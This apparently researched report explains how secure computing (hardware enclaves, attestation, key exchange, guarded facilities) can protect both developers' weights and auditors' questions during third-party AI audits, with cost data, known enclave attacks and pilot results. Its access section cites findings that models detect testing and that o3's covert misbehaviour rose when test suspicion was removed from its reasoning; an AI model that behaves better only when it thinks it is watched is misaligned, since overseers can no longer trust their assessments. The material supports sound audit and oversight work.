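# Cloud or on-premise secure computing for third-party AI audits: cost, scaling and control of data

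## What does a third-party AI audit need from the computers it runs on?

In a third-party AI audit, an organisation independent of the developer examines the developer's AI system. Some auditors test a single model to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. Others look at the developer as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, and defines such auditing by its need for "deep, secure access to non-public information". The computers that hold this information during an audit have to protect it. Auditors and developers can rent cloud machines whose hardware encrypts the work while it runs, or use machines in a guarded facility that one of them, or a neutral body, controls.

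SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An auditor testing for biological risk may hold questions that no outsider has seen, and some are dangerous in themselves because a detailed question about a pathogen can reveal part of the answer. The auditor does not want to send these questions to a company that could train its next model on them. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model, so the developer does not want to put them on a nonprofit's server. But the test requires the questions and the weights to be in the same computer's memory.

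### The material that needs protection

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what each side of a typical audit might not want to show the other. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe the hazards in the by-products of testing, such as transcripts. Following both papers, the table lists an audit's confidential material, called audit data here.

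| Audit data | Who guards it, and from whom | What a leak costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | The developer, from the auditor, rivals and thieves | Others can run the model outside the developer's control |
| Design, training methods and training data | The developer, mainly from rivals | Rivals can copy the methods; the data may bring copyright or privacy claims |
| Test questions | The auditor, from the developer and the public | Later models may learn the answers in training; dangerous questions may help attackers |
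| Test methods and scoring | The auditor, from the developer | The developer can raise the score without making the model safer |
| Transcripts of test runs | Both, from outsiders | Readers learn the questions, the hazardous answers and the ways around safeguards |
| Findings | Both, until publication | Attackers learn of weaknesses that the developer has not yet repaired |

The developer's concern is partly commercial. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Even a description of a model's design is therefore useful to a rival. Developers also hold versions of their models without safety training, which answer dangerous requests that the public version refuses. Auditors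 ask for these versions because they show the upper limit of what the model can do.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its outputs, which sometimes include the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers). A typical test would ask the model a fixed set of virology questions many times, with the safety filters on and then off, and count the correct answers. This takes hardly any secure computing, because the weights stay on the developer's machines and the auditor needs only an ordinary computer and an account on the developer's application programming interface (API).

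The questions, however, travel to the developer's servers, where staff could log and read them. Some developers promise "zero data retention", meaning that they will not keep the prompts and replies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records Anthropic's statement that its external evaluations use this setting. Bucknall and colleagues question whether an auditor could ever verify such a promise. They cite the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, who tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and did not send the fully private puzzles through the company's interface.

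Black-box testing also misses problems because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour).

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals. An auditor might see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and could then estimate its average performance without asking every question dozens of times. Charnock and colleagues also class fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on data the auditor chooses, as grey-box access. In one test, the auditor trains the model to stop refusing requests and then measures what it can do. Grey-box access also exposes more of the developer's information. Researchers have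 used log-probabilities to work out the internal dimensions of commercial models.

With white-box access, the auditor sees the model's weights, its design and its internal activity as it runs. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a test that needs this access, which checks whether a model detects that it is being tested. Models increasingly do, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness stated in the text, so an auditor who could read only the text would have missed most of it.

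A related experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. When the researchers deleted such suspicions from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%; when they inserted suspicions, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They did not need the weights, but they had to edit the model's reasoning midway, which an ordinary interface does not allow. Apollo Research audits models commercially and has an interest in deeper access, though the developers helped produce both sets of figures.

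According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside auditor had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release, as of January 2026. Developers fear that an auditor who sees enough of the model's internal activity could reconstruct parts of it. They could limit that risk by building a richer interface and keeping the weights on their own servers, but the auditor would then have to run its analysis code there too. One proposal of this kind requires the developer to read and approve all the auditor's code before it runs.

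### Why auditors need confidentiality too

Most proposals for secure audits protect the developer, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that the auditor needs protection just as much. They define P(D) as the information the developer wants to keep private and R(A) as the information the auditor requires from the developer. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap, meaning that P(D) ∩ R(A) is not empty. Similarly, P(A) is the information the auditor wants to keep private and R(D) is the information the developer requires from the auditor. The problem is mutual if P(A) ∩ R(D) is not empty either.

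Model weights fall into P(D) ∩ R(A) as soon as an auditor wants white-box access. Test questions can fall into P(A) ∩ R(D), even though the developer doesn't need the questions themselves. The developer wants assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits and handling secrets carefully, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the auditor work, which reveals the questions.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the possible result with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars had software that detected the official US test from the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues suspect that Volkswagen could not have done this without knowing the test in such detail. An AI developer would not need such an elaborate method, because it usually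 knows when an audit is taking place and controls the model throughout.

One objection to secret tests is that they escape the public scrutiny that would keep auditors honest. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors, and that less sensitive tests could stay open. Another objection is that a developer that knows the method can help the auditor do better. After an early audit by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more had they known the approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors deeper access and accept that auditors will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew.

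The argument for keeping an auditor's questions secret from the developer rests on incentives, and its proponents report no case of a developer training on them. Secrecy also can't stop a model from recognising a test on its own. But it makes scores easier to interpret, because once the questions may have leaked, nobody can tell whether a model scored better because it is safer or because it had already seen them.

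### How much access the EU expects

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the text on the *AI Act Documents* website, developers that sign the Code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external auditor's test runs without the auditor's express permission. Auditors must have proper information security and agree to protect commercial secrets.

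Signatories also promise auditors "adequate" access, which may include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories need no external auditor if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The Code defines "appropriate" measures as best practice, the state of the art, or something even more innovative, but does not specify what each would mean for an audit. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 to fill this gap.

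| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Matching standard in the Code | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box testing, including versions without safeguards | Basic facts, such as the model's standing instructions and the topics left out of training | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning and log-probabilities | More detail on the developer's own test methods and on the tools the model can use | State of the art | Models with clearly greater capabilities |
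| AL3 | AL2, plus full view of internal activity and custom forms of training | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or a release that hinges on the audit |

The matching is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the Code, and they concede that others may read it differently. Apollo Research, writing four months later, wanted the minimum access for state-of-the-art tests of deception and loss of control to include the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues place full access to that activity at AL3, beyond the state of the art. Secure computing bears on this disagreement because they consider AL3 suitable where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box work. They think developers can already provide AL2.

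Access also includes enough time to do the audit. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most audits. NPR reports that SecureBio had agreed on five for Astra, received four, and narrowed its assessment. An auditor with four days can't use a secure machine that takes two weeks to prepare.

### The two options

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware encrypts and isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read what runs in it. Confidential computing means running work inside enclaves, so that data stays protected during processing as well as in storage and in transit. Before the auditor or the developer releases any secrets, either can request an attestation, which is a report signed by the hardware that identifies exactly which software the enclave is running. A confidential cloud rents out machines with enclaves.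 The auditor's questions could be run on the developer's model there without the auditor, the developer or the cloud company seeing both the questions and the model's weights.

The on-premise option is a dedicated secure facility, a physically guarded place with machines reserved for sensitive work. The auditor, the developer or a neutral body may control it. A neutral body would resemble the trusted intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues describe, which sees the whole audit and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect this arrangement to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control.

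An auditor can buy the same enclave hardware that cloud providers use and install it in a locked room, which gives both encryption and physical security. If the room holds ordinary servers instead, the auditor has to trust everyone with an administrator's password. Since encryption is available either way, the choice between cloud and on-premise also depends on who owns the machine and the building it is in. The Code lists both kinds of protection for unreleased weights: attested enclaves "as appropriate" while the weights are in use, and restricted, regularly inspected data centres.

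Some audits test small models on sensitive data. An auditor might check whether a hospital's software underestimates the risk to some groups of patients, or whether a bank's credit model wrongly turns down more applicants from one district than from another. Such a model may fit on a laptop, but the auditor needs real records and outcomes to test it, often including the details people most want to keep private, such as ethnicity or illness. If the hospital or bank bought the model from a supplier, three parties have something to protect. Privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, can also limit where the records may go. Because these audits need little computing power, the choice between cloud and on-premise computing depends mainly on who may lawfully hold the data.

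### Why demand is growing

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

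In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

The European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, the date given in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may decline to follow the Code, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the EU AI Act.

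## How does a confidential cloud keep an audit secret, and what can break it?

When an auditor rents a machine in a confidential cloud, neither the auditor nor the developer ever sees it. Both rely on the machine's attestation, which depends on steps Intel or AMD took when making the processor.

### From the chip to the attestation

Intel's current enclave technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each turns a whole virtual machine (a rented share of a server that behaves like a separate computer) into an enclave. Intel's older SGX protects single programs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an audit can use this hardware.

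During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key so anyone can check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

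Each time an enclave starts, the processor also makes a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's, can read the key, so a technician who copied the memory should get only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encrypted memory does little to protect an audit if the program running inside it is malicious, because that program could send the auditor's questions out over the network. An administrator who can log in remotely could also replace a harmless program with a malicious one. The enclave therefore needs a minimal operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and outsiders need a way to check that the enclave started this system.

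They can check it by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before passing control to it: the firmware, then the operating system, then the program that launches applications, then the audit application. The processor signs these hashes to produce the attestation.

The auditor and the developer each check the report themselves. They trace the signature back to the chip maker's certificate, confirm that the report contains a random number they just sent (otherwise someone could replay an old report), and compare every hash with the value they expect. If any hash differs, they send nothing.

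They can also send their data ahead in encrypted form and hold back only the key. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) describe an example they built for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which an encrypted AI model analyses sample health data on a Microsoft cloud machine with Intel TDX. The machine sends its attestation to an Intel checking service, which returns a signed token. The machine presents this token to a key broker, which compares it with a list of approved values. If the token matches, the broker requests the decryption key from a separate key store, which applies its own rules before releasing the key.

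The NIST report, IR 8320E, is a draft from May 2026. One of its authors works at Intel and its example relies on Intel's services, though Bartock and colleagues present the example as only one possible design. They claim only that the key stays hidden "under normal operation" on a machine with up-to-date patches.

### The key exchange

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how two parties can send secrets to the same enclave. In a simplified version of the paper's notation, M is the developer's model and T is the auditor's test code and questions.

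1. The enclave makes a key pair, (pk, sk) ← KeyGen(). It publishes the public key pk and keeps the private key sk.
2. The processor signs an attestation A = (pk, h, σ), where h stands for the software hashes and σ is the signature over pk and h.
3. The developer checks A and uses pk to create a fresh key and a locked copy of it, (k₁, c₁) ← Encapsulate(pk). It sends the enclave c₁ and the encrypted model, Encrypt(k₁, M).
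4. The auditor checks A and does the same with a key of its own, (k₂, c₂) ← Encapsulate(pk). It sends c₂ and Encrypt(k₂, T).
5. The enclave unlocks both keys, k₁ ← Decapsulate(sk, c₁) and k₂ ← Decapsulate(sk, c₂), and decrypts M and T inside its protected memory.

The auditor never holds k₁ and the developer never holds k₂, so neither can read what the other has sent, and the cloud company sees only encrypted traffic. The signature has to cover pk as well as the hashes. Otherwise an attacker on the network could forward a genuine attestation with its own public key in place of pk, then decrypt what the auditor and the developer sent in reply.

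A developer may also store the encrypted weights between audits, and whoever controls the long-lived key can decrypt them outside the enclave. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, compares three places to keep that key.

The cloud company's own key store is the most convenient place to keep the decryption key. But the cloud company then has access to both the key and the machines, and an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could change the rule that only the enclave may decrypt. The developer can avoid this by running a key store on its own computer, provided its engineers can write software that checks attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult. The key can also stay inside the enclave, though on some systems engineers would then have to keep the enclave running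 permanently to avoid losing the key.

If a version of the enclave software has a flaw, the developer also has to remove that version from the list of approved hashes. Otherwise, an attacker can start it, pass the check and exploit the flaw. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key store offline until it is needed. That would suit an audit, which lasts only days or weeks.

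### Why the auditor must be able to rebuild the software

A matching hash shows that a program is unchanged, but not what the program does. If the developer supplies both the enclave software and its hash, finding the same hash in the attestation tells the auditor only that the developer's program is running. That program may contain a line of code that saves the auditor's questions.

Publishing the source code solves only part of the problem, because the enclave runs a compiled version. Compiling the same code twice often produces files that differ slightly, if only in a time stamp, and therefore have entirely different hashes. Engineers can remove these variations so that the same source always produces an identical file, which is called a reproducible build. The auditor can then read the source code, compile it and calculate the hash that the attestation should contain. A small auditor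 can leave this work to someone it trusts. Trask and colleagues point out that all honest rebuilders get the same values, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

When a reproducible build is impossible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or taking a program from an independent organisation that publishes such checks. Whoever compiles the program can add something to it, so a build from the developer alone gives the auditor no assurance. The computer that compiles the program also needs protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a 2016 conference talk about enclave builders who downloaded their tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have inserted malicious code.

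Existing clouds do not fully meet this standard. Trask and colleagues used Google's Confidential Space, whose operating system has open source code and published hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact versions because Google's build process takes private signing keys as an input. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation. An auditor has to trust Google on both points, which is more awkward when a Google model is under audit, as it was in their pilot.

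### Keeping the auditor and the developer from reading each other's data

The measures described so far protect the enclave's users from the cloud company. An audit has two users who do not trust each other, and each brings code. Even with a genuine attestation, the developer's code for running the model could write the auditor's questions to a file that the developer collects later, and the auditor's scoring code could copy the developer's weights.

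Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could agree on a short program that takes two bank balances, outputs the richer person's name, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would check the enclave's attestation before entering a balance, and the method works because both can read the whole program.

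In an audit, each side's code may be as secret as its data, so Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive passages. A software tool checks that the hidden passages call only functions on an approved list, such as ordinary arithmetic, which cannot send data over the network or save it where outsiders could reach it. Each side reads the visible code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. Whoever rents the machine has one extra power, to switch it off.

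The tool can do this only if the model's code consists of functions from public software libraries. The code for Google's model did not, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering for a pilot. The auditor therefore agreed to go ahead with some code it could not inspect.

The parties also have to restrict what leaves the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues run the audit in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave, and release a single combined result, R, with an attestation that ties R to the hashes of the model and the tests. If R is the number of correct answers to 1,000 questions, it has 1,001 possible values and carries about 10 bits of information. The weights of a large model take up trillions of bits, far too many to leak through one score.

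Such a strict limit leaves the auditor with less information. A score does not show whether the model refused a question, misunderstood it or recognised it as a test, and an auditor would normally read the transcripts to find out. But transcripts contain the questions and are long enough to hide stolen data in. Under Trask and colleagues' scheme, the parties agree, when they submit their code, on who will receive the results.

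### From the processor to the GPU

Large AI models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU is separate from the main processor and has its own memory, so the processor's encryption does not cover it. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protections. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these GPUs isolate their memory, switch off the debugging tools and performance counters that could reveal the data, and produce their own attestation.

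The processor and the GPU can each have an enclave. The processor's enclave then decrypts the questions and the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them into its private memory, runs the calculation and encrypts the answer before returning it. Alternatively, only the GPU has the key, and the processor passes on encrypted data that it cannot decrypt.

A cloud company can also attach a GPU without these features to the processor's enclave and block all other programs from using it. Data then travels between the processor and the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight". Models too large for one GPU also need protected links between GPUs.

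### How much speed the encryption costs

Most of the extra work in a GPU enclave comes from encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and the GPU, because the GPU calculates on unencrypted data in its private memory. If a job moves D gigabytes between the two chips, encryption adds e seconds per gigabyte, and the calculation itself takes T seconds, the job slows down by a fraction of roughly e × D / T.

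A written question-and-answer test keeps D small, since a question is a few hundred bytes long and the GPU may work on the answer for several seconds. The weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes but cross only once, so they slow a short audit proportionally more than a long one. White-box tests could move far more data than written ones. If a model has 80 layers that each produce 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), exporting all of that activity would move 1.28 megabytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the text alone. An auditor could avoid much of this transfer by analysing the activity on the GPU and exporting only the findings.

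Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 article on the technical blog of NVIDIA, which makes the GPU. They report no timings from their own audit. The figure is plausible for written questions because little data moves, but an auditor can't assume it holds for white-box work.

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, who do not sell GPUs, measured the cost of a processor enclave without a GPU. They ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

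| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%. It more than doubled the cost because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine at twice the hourly price to get four cores inside it. The lack of a GPU had a much larger effect on speed and cost. A GPU ran a more precise version of the same model about 110 times as fast as the enclave, at 1/48 of the cost.

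Schnabl and colleagues estimated that a finished system with GPU enclaves might reduce the overhead to a factor of five, which is still far above NVIDIA's 5%. An auditor that plans to use a GPU enclave should time its own tests on one before setting a budget.

### What the parties have to take on trust

An enclave reduces the number of organisations an auditor has to trust, but not to zero. In Trask and colleagues' account, the data stays secret unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the customer. The lowest layers of software, the processor's microcode and its security firmware, are closed source, so no outsider can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable because the customer already relies on the chip maker for the signature, and because all customers get the same firmware, so a cloud company cannot give one customer a special version. The attestation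 also identifies the firmware version, so an auditor can refuse old versions with known flaws.

Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, reports that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check their microcode, which could let an attacker load a malicious version. MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, a server maker's list of fixes, describes another AMD flaw, for which AMD has released a fix. That flaw could have let the software that manages a cloud's virtual machines tamper with enclave memory. The cloud company controls that software, so it would not have had to open the server.

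An attacker can also get information without breaking the encryption, by reading side channels, which are traces of a computation such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in the timeline on Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic class side channels as a hardware risk, which an enclave's users can reduce mainly by watching for new disclosures and installing patches quickly.

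Other risks come from how people set up the system. For instance, some enclaves have a debug mode that lets an operator watch the program run. If the key store releases a key to an enclave in this mode, the operator can probably also decrypt the weights outside the enclave.

### Physical attacks on enclave memory

Between December 2024 and October 2025, academic researchers published four attacks on the memory of enclave servers, all using cheap equipment. BadRAM, by a team from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham, affected AMD processors and required about $10 of equipment, according to The Record's *BadRAM*. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* says an attacker with full control of the operating system could also carry it out, without touching the server, if the server has non-compliant memory modules. SecurityWeek reported that some manufacturers leave their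 modules unlocked. AMD issued firmware updates and added a field to the attestation that shows whether the server has passed the relevant check.

Much of the same team followed with the Battering RAM attack in autumn 2025, using a device that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven described the attack as evidence that the hardware was still vulnerable after the earlier software fixes. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that, around the same time, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University broke the attestation of Intel's SGX with second-hand electronics.

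Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Members of the WireTap team then extended their work to the newer DDR5 and to Intel's and AMD's newest enclaves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack affects nearly all server enclaves on the market. The attack takes three minutes, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

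| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Products affected | Vendors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | Physical access, or control of the server's software if its memory modules are non-compliant | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors | AMD rated it medium severity and issued firmware updates |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Both called it out of scope; Intel recommended an extra protection setting on newer processors |
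| WireTap, autumn 2025 | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, with DDR4 memory | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and a modified operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; attestation of NVIDIA GPUs | Intel and AMD called it out of scope and planned no fix |

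TEE.fail also requires the attacker to alter the server's operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. This requirement would stop someone who has only physical access to the server, but not a dishonest cloud company, which already controls the operating system.

The most serious effect for an audit is on attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. Anyone with such a key can sign attestations for a computer that has no working enclave. The researchers also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran unprotected AI workloads while passing NVIDIA's check. An auditor could therefore find that every hash matches and still send its questions to an ordinary server. Guarding the rented machine would not prevent this if the auditor accepts an attestation from any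 genuine chip, because the attacker could take the key from a chip bought elsewhere.

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results, but say they never designed their memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access to the server. Intel took this position on WireTap and Battering RAM, citing a paper it published in 2021, and repeated it in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). SC Media reported that neither company would issue a fix for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot update the memory encryption in current processors, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

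In December 2025, AMD released updates for a flaw in its security firmware, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* classes that attack as physical and out of scope too. AMD may have made this exception because it can replace firmware on chips it has already sold.

### Who can touch the machine

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make spying on an enclave uneconomic rather than impossible. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for a memory attack would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues carried one out for under $1,000. Neither sum would deter a serious thief of a leading model's weights, but a single employee or a hobbyist could afford the lower one, so the protection now depends on keeping such people away from the server.

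The Record's article on BadRAM lists corrupt cloud company employees and law enforcement among those who might get physical access to a server in a commercial cloud. Authorities can also serve a legal order on the cloud company without opening a server. Intel advises customers to find out how well a machine's owner protects it physically, and notes that the owner can use platform certificates to show which machines it controls. Chuang and colleagues describe two stricter remedies that some enclave operators have begun to adopt. Customers can demand proof that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept attestations only from a list of individual processors in places they know to be safe. An auditor and a developer could agree on such a list before an audit.

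RAND, a US research institute, recommends confidential computing for the models whose theft would do the most harm. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND also wants the enclave to protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their memory encryption does not fully protect against them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders and experts in AI security to rank the most important work in the field. Confidential computing came fourth, and a new tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights came eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers.

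Moving the same hardware out of the cloud gives physical access to whoever hosts it. The auditor's staff could attack an enclave in their building to get the weights, while the developer's staff could attack one in theirs to get the questions.

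## What have trials of confidential-cloud audits shown?

Researchers have tried confidential-cloud audits in at least four projects since 2024. The earliest project used public files in place of the model and the questions. By August 2026, outside auditors had tested one of Google's commercial models in an enclave, using questions they wanted to keep from Google.

### A rehearsal with public files

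*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that tested whether two organisations could agree on a joint computation and then run it in an enclave. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for computing on data its owner does not want to hand over, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The pilot used GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of AISI's secret tests.

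The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing. Anthropic and AISI each set up a server for their own files and opened their firewalls to the other machines. The audit then took four steps.

1. Each organisation published a mock version of its files, with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock files, and submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use the real ones.
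3. Both organisations read and signed the code without seeing each other's data. Either could check the enclave's attestation for itself.
4. The enclave received the real files over an encrypted connection, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the computation and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues attributed even this time to immature software and expected ordinary engineering to shorten it.

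A real audit would probably take people much longer, because five rows of data and a public model give lawyers and security staff little to object to. The team had planned to record how long each organisation needed to approve its participation, but they report no figure. They also did not try to hide the model's design, though a developer would normally insist on doing so. Participants found the process too technical and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

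OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed its main goal because neither organisation had trusted the enclave with anything confidential.

### What an enclave does to the test results

Schnabl and colleagues, whose speed measurements appear above, also checked whether a model gives the same answers inside an enclave as outside it. They used three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (documents to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to provoke harmful replies). Because Amazon's enclaves had limited memory, the team compressed the Llama model by storing each of its 8 billion numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduced their total size from about 16 gigabytes to 4.

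| Set-up | Price per hour | Cost per token, as a multiple of the GPU's | Correct answers on MMLU | Summary quality | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, compressed model | $0.38 | 48 | 51.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, compressed model | $0.19 | 22 | 52.6% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, compressed model | $0.38 | 25 | 48.6% | 0.49 | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | $0.89 | 1 | 58.9% | 0.58 | 2.6% |

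The summary score measures how close the model's summary comes to a reference summary, and higher is better.

The enclave's cost is about 48 times that of the GPU. The "21.7×" in the paper's introduction could easily be mistaken for this figure, but it compares the ordinary four-core processor with the GPU.

The enclave does not seem to have changed the answers. The three compressed set-ups scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU, and with 500 questions, chance can easily move a score by two percentage points. The GPU's score was clearly higher, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the model's greater precision and the longer texts it could take in at once.

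Compression is therefore a problem for an auditor testing the limits of a model's abilities, because a weakened version may fail a dangerous task that the original would complete. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave compress the model itself and sign a statement linking the compressed version to the original. They believe this would let a developer convince others that an audit of the compressed version is a valid approximation. But the signature proves only where that version came from, so the auditor would still have to measure how much ability the model had lost. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, the model lost little at 4 bits, getting 56.2% of its valid MMLU answers right, against 57.5% at 8 bits. At 2 bits it often failed to give a valid answer.

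For longer tests, time would be a bigger obstacle than money. The enclave takes about 15 hours to generate 100,000 tokens, compared with 8 minutes on the GPU. The benchmarks were manageable because the replies were short, usually five tokens for a multiple-choice answer and a median of 38 for a summary. If a model instead wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each of 500 questions, the enclave would need about a month and $290, while the GPU would need seven hours and $6. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to have a fivefold overhead. If they mean five times the cost of an ordinary GPU, the same test would cost about $30 on a GPU enclave.

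In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave also publishes the score and its attestation in a public log. A customer can later ask for proof that the model answering their questions is the one that earned the score. This would expose a developer that submitted one model for audit and sold another. They built the system with an open model and public questions, and one team acted as both developer and auditor. Their trial measured the machines' performance but left out the negotiations that took most of the time in 2024.

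### A commercial model and unseen questions

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outside organisations had tested a Google model without seeing its weights and without showing Google their questions. The paper by Trask and colleagues cited in the previous section is the technical report on this trial. As far as they know, no developer had given an outside auditor an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

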